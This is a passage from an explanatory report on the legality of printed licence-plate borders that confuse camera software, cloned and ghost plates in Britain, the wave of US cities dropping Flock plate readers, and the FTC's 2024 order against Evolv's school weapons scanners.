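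The amendment may also have helped anyone who wants to use a border like the one from the University of Texas. That border leaves the number in plain view, so a driver could argue that it obscures nothing. House staff seem to have understood the exception more narrowly. The Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as allowing frames that interfere with recording information "other than the license plate number or validation sticker". On that reading, a border that prevents a camera from recording the number is still illegal. However, the analysis is not an official statement of what legislators intended, and a court could reasonably decide either way. The amendment does not help Jordan's case for his overlay, because the overlay lies across the number.

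### Is a printed border lawful in Texas?

Texas went through the same cycle two decades earlier. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a later proposal explains that the state changed its law in 2003 to curb products designed to defeat enforcement cameras, and that some police agencies then read it as banning many ordinary plate brackets. A federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, agreed that the new wording covered frames that hid protected parts of a plate. The state's highest criminal court went further in *State v. Johnson* (Presiding Judge Keller, 2007), holding that a driver broke the law if a frame covered any part of the plate's original design, even a picture.

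In *State of Texas v. Johnson, Craig Hill*, Judge Cochran accepted that the statute meant this but called it "an uncommonly bad law" because it let police stop and search almost anyone. Legislators later relaxed it. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, a frame is now illegal if it hides half or more of the word "Texas".

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is lawful because it sits outside the plate and hides no letter, number or part of the state's name. The frame cases support them up to a point, since those drivers were in trouble for covering something. Much of the Texas Transportation Code's *Wrong, Fictitious, Altered, or Obscured License Plate* also concerns whether a plate can be read. It prohibits, for example, blurring or reflective matter that "significantly impairs the readability" of the number. A police officer standing behind the researchers' car could easily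 read its plate.

The weak point is another clause in the same section, 504.945, which applies to a plate with a coating, covering "or other material" that distorts its "angular visibility or detectability". Like Florida's statute, the clause doesn't specify whether a person or a machine does the detecting. A prosecutor could cite the researchers' own tests, in which the border roughly halved the number of plates the software read correctly, as evidence of reduced detectability. The defence would reply that a plate doesn't "have" a material that only surrounds it, but the courts applied the earlier law to frames, which also surround plates. The prosecutor could add that legislators were thinking of cameras when they rewrote the law in 2003.

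The argument for the border is therefore reasonable but untested, and the first driver to rely on it may face the legal costs of testing it. Even a driver who would win in court could be stopped, since an officer needs only probable cause to believe there has been a traffic violation. Texas has a separate offence for plate flippers, but that doesn't cover a printed border. In TDCAA's *Transportation Code 504.9465*, an administrator on a Texas prosecutors' forum suggested using section 504.945 for anything that merely obscures a plate.

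### Readable by whom?

Another Florida statute, section 316.605, sets a rule for human readers. It requires the plate to be "plainly visible and legible" from 100 feet (about 30 metres), which an officer can check by eye and a driver can check in advance. Marsey describes a 2019 case in which an appeal court applied this test to a dealer's frame covering "MyFlorida.com" and "Sunshine State". The plate was still clearly visible from 100 feet, so the frame was lawful, and the court threw out the evidence that police had found after the stop.

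A rule that plates must be readable by machines is much harder to obey or enforce, because readability depends on the machine. The Texas border made one open-source reader less accurate in sunlight and more accurate with a flash. If legality depended only on whether a reader could read the plate, the same border might be illegal by day and legal at night, and a software update could change that again. Florida's requirement that the driver act "knowingly" protects someone whose novelty frame happens to interfere with a camera, but not someone who bought a pattern for that purpose, even if the pattern barely works.

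Britain's rules fall between Florida's and Texas's. The Road Vehicles (Display of Registration Marks) Regulations 2001 prohibit treating a plate so that its characters are harder to distinguish by eye, or so that a camera can't take a true photograph of it. This covers a film that spoils the photograph. It arguably doesn't cover a pattern that leaves the photograph clear and confuses only the software, though a court might disagree. British police have had little reason to test the question so far, because drivers there have simpler ways to avoid being identified.

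### Cloned and ghost plates in Britain

The two main methods in Britain are cloned plates, which carry the number of another, legitimate vehicle, and "ghost plates", which use a transparent film to make the number undetectable to cameras. The Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*, issued in September 2026, describes both. The American patterns try to achieve the same effect as ghost plates, but through computation. Cloning doesn't depend on a weakness in the software, because the camera reads the false number correctly.

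Estimates of how many drivers do this vary widely. According to Auto Express, police recorded 21,000 ghost-plate offences in one year, and the National Police Chiefs' Council estimated that there could be as many as 20,000 cloned cars. BVRLA's *Crackdown on illegal number plates* quotes official figures showing that reports of suspected cloning rose from 7,430 in 2021 to 11,395 in 2025. In December 2025, a cross-party group of MPs warned that one in 15 vehicles had illegal plates, according to IOTA's *MPs warn one in 15 vehicles have illegal number plates*. With roughly 40 million vehicles on British roads, that would be about 2.7 million, more than 100 times the number of recorded ghost-plate offences.

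These figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. The number of recorded offences depends on how hard the police look, and a ghost plate that works leaves them few traces to find. Owners tend to report cloning after receiving somebody else's fine, so a cloned car that is never fined may go unnoticed. More reports could also mean that more owners know to complain. "Illegal" plates can include those with the wrong lettering that cameras read perfectly well. Regtransfers' *The future of car number plates in the UK* calls the headlines about the MPs' report melodramatic, though Regtransfers sells number plates. The government has promised research to measure the problem better, according to evidence from the BNMA (2026), a trade body for plate makers.

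The MPs recommended a standard plate design with security features, a ban on "3D" and "4D" plates, annual fees and audits for plate sellers, and penalty points for drivers with illegal plates, with repeat offenders losing their vehicles, according to SWVaux's *Parliamentary group uncovers widespread number plate illegality, putting national security at risk* (2025). Britain has about 34,000 licensed sellers. The MPs found that some worked from private homes without background checks and that some owners had serious criminal convictions, according to GB News' *DVLA under pressure to launch new number plate rules*.

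The government took up much of this in its Road Safety Strategy of January 2026, but has been slow to turn it into law. The minister Greenwood (2026) told Parliament in *Vehicle Number Plates* that a non-compliant plate currently brings a £100 fixed penalty, and that driving with a cloned one can mean up to two years in prison. The strategy opened a consultation on adding penalty points and vehicle seizure. The consultation closed on 11 May, but by September the Department for Transport had not announced a decision on either measure.

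The British Standards Institution has consulted separately on a stricter plate standard, and ministers have promised tighter checks on sellers. The most concrete step so far is a new policing centre, which will share intelligence between English forces and test goggles that show officers when a plate has been made unreadable to cameras. These laws are hard to enforce mainly because police usually rely on cameras to catch drivers, and the goggles would let officers identify plates that the cameras cannot read.

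### Whom the laws catch

The case for these laws is strongest where hiding a plate harms somebody else. A driver who dodges a toll leaves others to pay for the road, and one who flees a crash may leave an injured person with no one to claim against. Owners whose plates are cloned get fines for journeys they never made, a particular nuisance for rental companies with large fleets. The MIB, the British insurers' body that compensates victims of uninsured drivers, supports tougher penalties for ghost plates for this reason. Police also use plate readers to find stolen cars. In a separate opinion in the Texas frame case, Judge Johnson accepted that plates' role in solving crimes was a legitimate reason to regulate them, but added that "not every regulation can be justified".

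Opponents argue that Florida's law protects the cameras as well as the public. Ban the Cams' *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025) objects that it guarantees systems like Flock's a clear view of every car. Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, told Carscoops' readers that the law can punish people whose plates any human can read and who have committed no other crime. This objection is hard to answer when it comes to research. If a sticker counts as a device, a researcher who prints one and tests it on private land could face a longer jail term than a driver who uses it to avoid a toll camera and is charged only with obscuring a plate.

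Florida could fix this by exempting authorised testing, or by banning possession only for people who intend to use the device on a public road. Protest is harder to exempt, because a driver who covers a plate to object to police surveillance is just as hard to trace after a crash as one who wants to avoid a fine. Such drivers can still campaign against the cameras, and Florida itself ordered plate readers off its highway land in August 2026 (Plasencia, 2026, *Florida AG, law enforcement agencies issue comments on automated license plate readers*).

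### Do penalties reduce evasion?

Nobody seems to have shown that penalties deter these offences. Bankson justified Florida's tougher penalties by citing a 150% increase in covered or obscured plates between 2022 and 2023, without saying who had counted them or how. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about the effect of penalties, because the offence was a minor infraction in both years, as it had been since 2010. In Britain, reports of cloning rose by 53% in four years despite the threat of prison, though the threat may have kept the increase smaller.

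The chance of being caught may matter as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose a driver uses a ghost plate to avoid a £10 charge on 230 working days a year, saving £2,300. With a £100 penalty, the police would have to catch that driver 23 times a year to cancel the saving. With a £1,000 fine, three times would be enough, but a driver who expects never to be caught has no reason to care about either penalty. Penalty points would add a punishment that a well-off driver can't settle with money, and seizing the car would stop the offence for a while even if it deterred no one else.

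Florida's sudden change in penalties in October 2025 offers a fairly good opportunity to measure the effect. Toll operators there could compare the share of plates their cameras failed to read before and after that date, and compare the result with figures from a state that did not change its penalties. They would need to check a sample of the failures by eye to separate deliberate evasion from mud, rain and bent plates.

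## Why American cities and states are dropping plate readers

Between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, 284 American local governments cancelled plate reader contracts or let them lapse, nearly all with Flock Safety. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, lists these governments in a database, with a short reason for most. Many officials objected that federal immigration agents could search the records, or that police officers could use them to look for former partners. Evasion is not among the listed reasons, so the patterns that Jordan, Swearingen and the Texas researchers tested probably had little effect on these decisions.

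### How many have left

Published totals differ widely because groups count different things. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed vendor, such as Denver, which dropped Flock in February 2026 and turned to its competitor Axon. The *Flock Termination Tracker*, maintained by the Californian privacy group Secure Justice, includes suspensions but covers only Flock. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives Secure Justice's total for late August. Anderson gives one of DeFlock's two totals, and *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026) gives the other.

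| Counter | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Justice | Cancelled or lapsed contracts, any vendor | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |
| Secure Justice | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals, Flock only | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 |
| DeFlock | Cities that switched off cameras or cancelled, Flock or similar companies | Up to 21 August 2026 | At least 100 |
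| DeFlock | Cities that ended Flock contracts | Up to 23 September 2026 | More than 130 |

All three groups oppose the cameras or want tighter limits on them, so they have a reason to look hard for cancellations, although the Institute for Justice links its entries to a source. Its total isn't an exact count of separate decisions, because it lists Newport, Kentucky, twice and counts five Wisconsin agencies that withdrew in one joint statement as five. Some places cancelled before any camera went up.

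Even the highest total equals less than 6% of Flock's 5,000-plus law enforcement customers. The comparison is rough, partly because a single city can contain several agencies. It also ignores the number of cameras involved, and El Paso alone shut down 150.

Plate reader cancellations have accelerated. Common Dreams reported 82 from 2021 to May 2026, 39 of them in the first five months of 2026. More than 200 of the 284 entries in the Institute for Justice's database date from August 2026 or later.

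### Immigration searches and the first withdrawals

Austin let its trial of Flock's cameras lapse in mid-2025. Hamid (2025), in *Procurement Power*, a review for the digital rights group EFF, attributes this to residents who rejected a national network that served immigration enforcement. In August, an audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data, according to Berkeley PAB (2026), a police oversight board in California. The Illinois towns of Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts after the state investigation.

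Flock had insisted that it had no federal contracts, but then admitted to running a "pilot program" with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. On 25 August 2025 it announced a pause in its cooperation with federal law enforcement, which stopped federal agents from searching the system directly. In the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025), the attorney Michael Soyfer objected that agents could still ask local police to run a search or share their log-in, which he said had happened repeatedly.

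That objection stems from how the network shares data. A police department can open its records to other Flock customers, and officers elsewhere can then search them without asking each time. Flock told NPR that each customer has "sole authority over if, when, and with whom information is shared". But Michigan Public (2026) reported that many city officials discovered only afterwards how widely they had been sharing their data, and that the US Border Patrol had searched it. Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, cancelled after journalists revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times.

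Abortion raised a similar concern. Anderson reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the cameras to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Once a city in a state where abortion is legal shares its data nationally, it has little control over why officers elsewhere search it.

Some cities lost trust in Flock because cameras they had ordered off came back. Eugene, Oregon, learned from a resident that the company had reactivated one. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its 16 cameras removed in October 2025, and the next month Flock's technicians installed two more on a work order it should have cancelled, according to the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. The city called this a material breach and ended the contract. SlashGear's *Cities Are Fighting Back Against The Law-Breaking Flock License Plate Cameras* reports that Evanston residents saw cameras go back up after Flock had taken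 them down. The police chief of Menasha, Wisconsin, later told his council that Flock's conduct towards other municipalities had "greatly diminished my trust in the company".

Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously to withdraw in December 2025, according to the Institute for Justice, two months before the Super Bowl. That date also counts against a popular explanation for the withdrawals, a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring, Amazon's home camera company, which afterwards dropped a partnership with Flock. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, connected several withdrawals to the advertisement, including Flagstaff's.

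### Officers who searched for former partners

By August 2026 the Washington Post had found more than 50 cases of officers using plate reader databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or exes (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that one officer had used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner. The city dropped its cameras in September.

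Misuse of this kind changed council votes. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence. Columbus, Ohio, approved its contract in December 2024 and paused the cameras in September 2026 over an allegation against one of its officers. On 2 December the council president, Shannon Hardin, announced that a majority would not support renewal because "the public trust has been broken", as quoted in Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

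Some places have found it harder to punish the officers than to cancel the contract. San Jose fired an officer who had looked up a woman for his cousin, whom she had accused of domestic violence, and passed on information about her whereabouts. Prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's laws on unauthorised searches do not cover plate reader data. In Lufkin, Texas, however, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony charges.

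Flock's system records which agency ran a search and the purpose it gave. An officer can enter a false purpose, so the record is useful only if somebody checks it. Chandler, Arizona, discontinued its Flock contract after an audit revealed misuse, and Woodburn, Oregon, did so after one showed that immigration agents had gained access. Better audit tools may therefore lose Flock some customers in the short run, even if they reduce abuse.

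Ordinary errors played a smaller part. Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their contract, after a city audit found that in two months they had investigated 161 owners whose cars Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. But the stated objection was to terms that gave the company ownership of the data, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Feder (2026) describes how Plymouth cancelled after the cameras wrongly flagged Feder's own car. Cumberland, Rhode Island, cancelled after a lawsuit over a false arrest. An arrest caused by someone deliberately impersonating another car could presumably end a contract too, but no such case seems to have come to light.

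### Florida and Texas step in

On 31 August 2026 Florida's transport department barred all makes of plate reader from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said a few days earlier that a drive to a petrol station was "none of the government's damn business" and that he did not want a "digital AI surveillance state". Eleven months before the ban, Florida had toughened its penalties for hiding a plate from the same cameras. The two policies are compatible because a state can want readable plates for tolls and traffic stops without wanting a searchable record of everyone's journeys.

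The state's ban did not apply to local roads, but several sheriffs stopped using Flock altogether. Leon County and three of its neighbours ended their contracts after the state revoked the permits for cameras on its land, as did the cities of Panama City and Live Oak. These decisions increase the number of cancellations but are weak evidence of what local officials thought of the cameras, because the state had already decided for them, at least on its own roads.

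On 28 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. At the time, the Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had secretly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to build a camera network. Abbott's spokesman cited the criminal investigations of officers. The city of Hewitt then cancelled its cameras for lack of state money, and Stephens County dropped its plan to install them.

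DeSantis and Abbott are both Republicans, and Lago Vista, the Texas town that voted unanimously to leave, backed Donald Trump by 20 points in 2024. Cambridge and Santa Cruz, which lean Democratic, had left months earlier. Party usually predicts a city's policing policy, but it has not predicted much here. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on Flock's network on 23 September.

Wyoming legislators have considered a bill stricter than Florida's bar. It would let cameras record only the plate and require police to delete each record within three minutes unless it was relevant to an investigation or a violation. This would protect drivers' privacy but make evasion easier, because police could no longer search the records by a car's make, colour or stickers when a driver had kept the camera from reading the plate correctly.

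### Flock's defence

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR in August 2026: "We don't own this data. We don't sell this data." He said that cities control how long the company stores the data and who can see it, and that people with concerns should take them to their city council. His claim about ownership is hard to reconcile with the objection from Los Angeles police the month before, though a company's managers may not think of data as theirs even when a contract gives the company broad rights over it. According to Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, Langley has also said that critics want to "normalize lawlessness" and "weaken public safety".

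The company has also changed its product. It told NPR early in 2026 that it had strengthened its audit tools and its controls on sharing over the previous year. In August, it shortened its default storage period and began cutting off officers who appeared to be misusing the system. These measures address complaints about officers more directly than complaints about immigration, because a search on behalf of a federal agent can look like any other police search.

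Flock had around 1,600 employees before October, when voluntary departures reduced its staff by 18%. *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company announced it would lay off another 28%. That would leave about 950 people at a company that investors had valued at $8.4 billion in April. *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that Flock attributed the cuts to slower growth. Flock also promised a new product to prevent abuse of its plate readers, which seems to be aimed at misuse by police rather than at drivers who hide their plates.

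Flock defends the cameras mainly by saying that they solve crimes. In their message to remaining staff, the founders wrote that a victim thanked them every day. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* appears on a news page alongside stories about a $50,000 generator that police recovered and a San Diego neighbourhood that ended a ten-year run of hate crimes. The San Diego story appeared three days after the city voted to leave Flock.

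Stories like these show that the cameras sometimes help, but not how many of the crimes police would have solved without them. Anderson mentions better evidence, a preliminary study suggesting that the cameras can deter car theft. But Salida, Colorado, cancelled because of a lack of results, and the sheriff of Bland County, Virginia, cited a "low recovery rate of stolen vehicles" as well as constitutional doubts.

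### Places that kept their cameras

No one appears to keep a list of cities that renewed, so their reasons are harder to find than those of cities that left. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, chose regulation because he considers the cameras an "incredibly effective crime-fighting tool". Under the rules he issued on 30 September, officers must state a legitimate purpose for each search, agencies must audit searches every month, and police must delete records within 30 days unless the records belong to an active investigation. Kehoe wants legislators to add serious penalties. In Atlanta, Flock's home city, the mayor ordered a 30-day review in August instead of cancelling.

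Denver kept using plate readers but switched vendors. Columbus may eventually do something similar. Its mayor, Andrew Ginther, still calls the technology valuable and wants an independent audit, better safeguards and "the right partner" before he considers it again. Los Angeles police were still negotiating with Flock in September.

Cities have less reason to keep plate readers as their neighbours drop them. Richmond, Virginia, will let its contract expire in July 2027, and its mayor said the tool is "less useful" now that other local governments have stopped using it. A stolen car soon crosses a city boundary, so part of what each customer pays for is access to other customers' cameras. Withdrawals could therefore continue even without a new scandal.

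### Did evasion play any part?

The reasons that officials gave for dropping plate readers fit the Washington Post's findings on misuse, published on 2 August 2026, much better than they fit the Def Con test, in which Swearingen and Donut Media drove their patterned Toyota past a Flock camera. In Stow, Massachusetts, for example, the police chief cancelled over misuse by officers. The best argument that the test led cities to withdraw is its timing, since it took place in August, when Secure Justice recorded 90 withdrawals, but dozens of cities had already left before the test.

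One-line reasons for dropping plate readers are weak evidence on their own. The Institute for Justice lists "community pushback" as the reason in Hays County, Texas, but Hamid writes that officials there asked for proof that the cameras worked and received none. Officials who worried about evasion might also keep quiet to avoid publicizing the weakness.

Some cities that dropped Flock also decided against replacing it with another company's plate readers. Albany, California, rejected a replacement contract with Motorola amid concerns about privacy and immigration, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon's cameras, and Tempe, Arizona, said it would not seek another supplier. If these cities had dropped Flock because they thought patterns could defeat its software, they would probably have asked the company for a fix or turned to a competitor.

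Security weaknesses influenced these decisions more than evasion did. *Flock haters cross political divides to remove error-prone cameras* (Belanger, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi called for a federal investigation, alleging that Flock handled personal data negligently and neglected good cybersecurity practice. Christiansburg, Virginia, and Monroe County, Indiana, later cited data security when they cancelled, and Ledyard, Connecticut, stopped collecting data after a breach. They were concerned that the wrong people might get into the records, which is a separate problem from drivers using patterns on their cars to keep information out.

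Public anger probably encouraged evasion more than evasion helped end contracts. Brady O'Rourke, a resident of Crystal, Minnesota, regularly holds a sign on a roof rake in front of the Flock camera near his house. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told NPR. He got the idea from a man in Florida who used a pool skimmer. This form of evasion requires no knowledge of the camera's software, but it works only while the protester is there. Crystal's police ended their involvement with Flock in September, citing residents' privacy concerns, so the protest may have mattered more for its publicity than for blocking the camera.

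Vandalism and theft are among the reasons local governments have given for dropping plate readers, while computed patterns that fool the cameras are not. NPR found reports of vandalism against Flock cameras in at least 36 states, where people had sawn them down, shot at them or driven into them. Langley warned that the vandals were committing a felony. The sheriff of King William County, Virginia, cancelled after vandals attacked the cameras, and Greenport, New York, cited both vandalism and public debate. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, thieves took half the cameras, and the sheriff decided not to renew.

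## Evolv weapons scanners in schools and the US consumer regulator's order

Evolv Technology sells walk-through weapons scanners to American schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, accused the company of misleading schools about what the scanners could find. A settlement let 65 school customers cancel their contracts, and five did. These schools had a more direct reason to leave than most of the cities that dropped Flock's plate readers, because Evolv's scanners had missed weapons, reportedly including a knife that a pupil then used to stab another. The known cases all look like ordinary misses, and nobody appears to have published a test in which people deliberately tried to get weapons past the scanner.

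### What Evolv promised

A conventional walk-through metal detector reacts to metal, so visitors usually have to empty their pockets. Evolv's Express scanner is designed to identify what kind of object a person is carrying. FTC commissioner Ferguson (2024) explains in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense an object's size, shape and composition. Software compares the result with stored "signatures" of weapons, and any alert shows guards where on the body to look.

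Evolv insisted that Express was not a metal detector. The FTC's complaint, quoted by EFF, called this "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metallic objects and harmless ones can set it off. That slightly overstates the case. A scanner that can tell a gun from keys is more useful than one that beeps at both, even if both detect only metal, so the main dispute is over how well Express tells them apart.

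Evolv's chief executive at the time, Peter George, repeatedly said that the scanner had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs, and all the large tactical knives", according to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023). When asked at an investor conference in June 2022 whether the scanner would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, he said, "We won't miss it." The Uvalde gunman had started firing before he entered the building.

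Evolv also told schools that pupils could walk in without emptying their pockets or bags, and that the scanners would cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. EFF says the scanners cost five times as much as traditional metal detectors, so these advantages were much of what a school was paying for.

### A stadium test and a stabbing in Utica

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv released a favourable 25-page report the following year. IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment, then obtained a 52-page version, apparently released by mistake, through a public records request. The longer report put the knife detection rate at just 58%, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

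BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or 10. With so few attempts, the true miss rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to about three-fifths. Even a quarter would be hard to reconcile with what George was telling customers.

Evolv said it had removed information from the public version for security reasons. George argued in a blog post that a vendor has to educate buyers without giving "bad actors" information they could use. That is a good reason to withhold a list of what the scanner misses, but an overall detection rate reveals much less. Evolv had also described the test as "fully independent" when it had paid for the research. The FTC later alleged that the company had helped design the test and remove unfavourable results from the report.

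George wrote that Evolv explained the scanner's limitations to its customers privately. Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent of schools in Utica, New York, shortly before the stabbing there, complained that he could not get the company to say which knives the scanner would find.

In March 2022, Utica bought scanners for 13 schools for $3.7 million. At a parents' night that October, a law enforcement officer walked through one twice with his service weapon and it did not react. On 31 October, a 17-year-old at Proctor High School stabbed another pupil, Ehni Ler Htoo, several times. The FTC says the knife was seven inches long, while the BBC says it was more than nine, perhaps because it included the handle. The FTC says the knife "reportedly" passed a scanner, and a source at the school told the BBC that security footage showed the attacker walking through one. Neither the officer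 nor the attacker seems to have done anything to fool the scanners.

According to the FTC, school officials then increased the sensitivity, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* says the rate had doubled, which implies it was about 25% before. In The Intercept's account, the schools had already raised the sensitivity before the stabbing, on Evolv's advice after the officer's visit. The scanner mistook a seven-year-old's lunch box for a bomb but did not sound an alarm on the day of the stabbing. If this is right, the schools may have raised the sensitivity more than once.

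In 2023 Evolv gave its customers a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company warned that the scanner would still miss some knives and would raise more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff. The FTC said in its announcement, probably by mistake, that Evolv introduced the setting to reduce false alarms. Evolv also suggested conveyor belts, so that staff could move harmless items out of the way by hand. A school that followed all this advice would pay more than it would for a metal detector and have much the same kind of entrance.

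Utica replaced the scanners at Proctor with 10 metal detectors but kept them in its other 12 schools because, Nolan said, the district could not afford to get rid of them. Staff in those schools later found three knives, each because someone had reported it. Nolan said New York State had reimbursed the district for 93% of the scanners' cost. That would put the district's own share of the $3.7 million at about $260,000, roughly what it spent on replacing some of them. A district that pays such a small share has less reason to check the vendor's claims before buying.

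Htoo sued Evolv, its contractor, the school district and the city in 2023. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* (2023) reports that his lawyers accused Evolv of deceiving the district and also accused school staff of ignoring Evolv's training materials. If staff did ignore them, they might have caught the knife with the same scanner by following them.

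### The New York subway trial

Other buyers were still interested in the scanners. In 2024 the mayor of New York, Eric Adams, announced that the city would try them in the subway. 404 Media quoted him as saying, "Facts don't matter if people don't believe they are in a safe environment." Some of Evolv's shareholders had just sued the company for exaggerating what the scanners could detect.

The trial ran from July to October, probably in 20 stations. According to EFF, the police recovered 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, and there were 118 false alarms. The scanners therefore flagged about 4% of harmless passengers. If all 12 knives came from alerts, about one alert in 11 was for a knife. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the trial "objectively a failure", according to StateScoop.

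The absence of guns is weak evidence that the scanners failed, because if one passenger in 5,000 carried a gun, a sample of 2,749 would contain no guns more than half the time. But the police would also have found no guns if the scanners had missed several, or if people carrying guns had seen the scanner and left, a form of evasion that a count of alerts cannot detect. The trial was too small to show whether the scanners could find guns in the subway, and it was not designed to show whether they deterred anyone from carrying one.

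### What the FTC's order forbids

On 26 November 2024 the FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to file a complaint and a settlement that Evolv had already signed. The complaint accused the company of making false or unsupported claims about Express and of misleading customers about the stadium test. By then, schools made up about half of Evolv's business, and its scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement order on 5 December. Evolv paid no penalty and did not admit the allegations.

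The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers claims about finding weapons, ignoring harmless items, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results and the use of artificial intelligence. Evolv may make these claims if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them, such as tests that qualified people have carried out objectively using methods their profession accepts. NBC 5 Chicago and EFF both wrongly described the order as banning such claims altogether, and EFF asked what the company had left to sell.

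The FTC can check compliance by posing as a customer. Evolv must keep a copy of every advertisement, and for eight years it must give a copy of the order to all managers who deal with the matters the order covers and to everyone who helps market its products.

The order sets no minimum detection rate and does not mention people who try to evade the scanner. Evolv could comply by publishing an accurate detection rate from tests in which volunteers carried weapons through and made no attempt to avoid detection. It would not have to warn schools that the scanner might be less likely to detect a weapon carried by a pupil who had planned how to get past it.

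In its complaint, as Ferguson summarises it, the FTC said that Evolv's Express scanner did not reliably find guns and knives at average settings, and that the false alarm rate rose as high as 50% at settings that found more. Evolv told NBC 5 Chicago that the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products. This is true in that the case concerned advertising and the scanners stayed in the schools, but the FTC's allegations seem to question directly whether the scanner worked.

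### A disputed right to cancel

Schools and districts could cancel their contracts if they had signed them between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. The order excluded those that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before buying, had bought 15 or more units, or had added units more than 45 days after they first used it. The regulator presumably reasoned that a school that had run a long trial or bought more units later knew what it was buying.

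Utica may not have qualified, since its board bought the scanners in March 2022. Two larger deals came too late to qualify. In 2023, after the FTC had started investigating, Louisville's schools agreed to spend $11.7 million, and in 2024 Baltimore's signed a $5.46 million contract, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

A school that cancelled would owe no further fees but would get no money back, because the FTC had brought the case under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section allows the FTC to seek injunctions, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it does not allow the FTC to recover money for past violations. The commissioners disagreed about whether the right to cancel was an injunction or a form of compensation.

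Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the complaint but thought the FTC had no power to include this right to cancel. Evolv's contracts did not let customers leave early, so a school that did would normally owe the remaining fees. She argued that waiving those fees rewrote the contract and amounted to a refund. Congress allows such remedies under another section of the act, which has its own requirements. If the FTC's reasoning was right, she wrote, it could also use an injunction to undo the sale of an extended warranty when a car dealer had deceived the buyer. She doubted that the Supreme Court would agree.

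Ferguson thought the right to cancel was lawful, though "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority. In law, undoing a contract traditionally means returning both sides to where they were before they signed it, but the order let Evolv keep everything schools had already paid. It only stopped the company from enforcing a contract it had won by deception, and Ferguson argued that continuing to enforce one could itself count as deception.

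Holyoak had a point about the money, because for a school with two years left to pay, being released from those payments is worth as much as a refund of the same amount. But on her view, Evolv could have kept collecting those fees unless the FTC brought a different kind of case. No court has decided who was right, because Evolv agreed to the order and both sides gave up their right to appeal.

### Why so few schools cancelled

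When it settled, Evolv (2024) estimated that customers could cancel about 237 scanners. In March 2025, after the 60-day period had ended, Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 eligible customers had asked to cancel a total of 24 scanners. All five wanted to keep using them until the end of the school year. Four other eligible customers had bought 10 more scanners. These are the company's figures, but the order requires it to keep records of who cancelled, and the FTC can ask to see them.

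The cancelled contracts brought in about $445,000 a year. That is about 0.4% of Evolv's annual recurring revenue, which was $110.5 million by mid-2025, according to MarketBeat's *Evolv Technologies Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Evolv stressed in its announcement that 92% of eligible customers had stayed, but staying required no action. A school that cancelled had to find a replacement for the scanners at its doors. Evolv had to send schools a notice that the FTC considered some of the company's marketing misleading, with a link to more information. The notice did not mention missed knives or false alarms.

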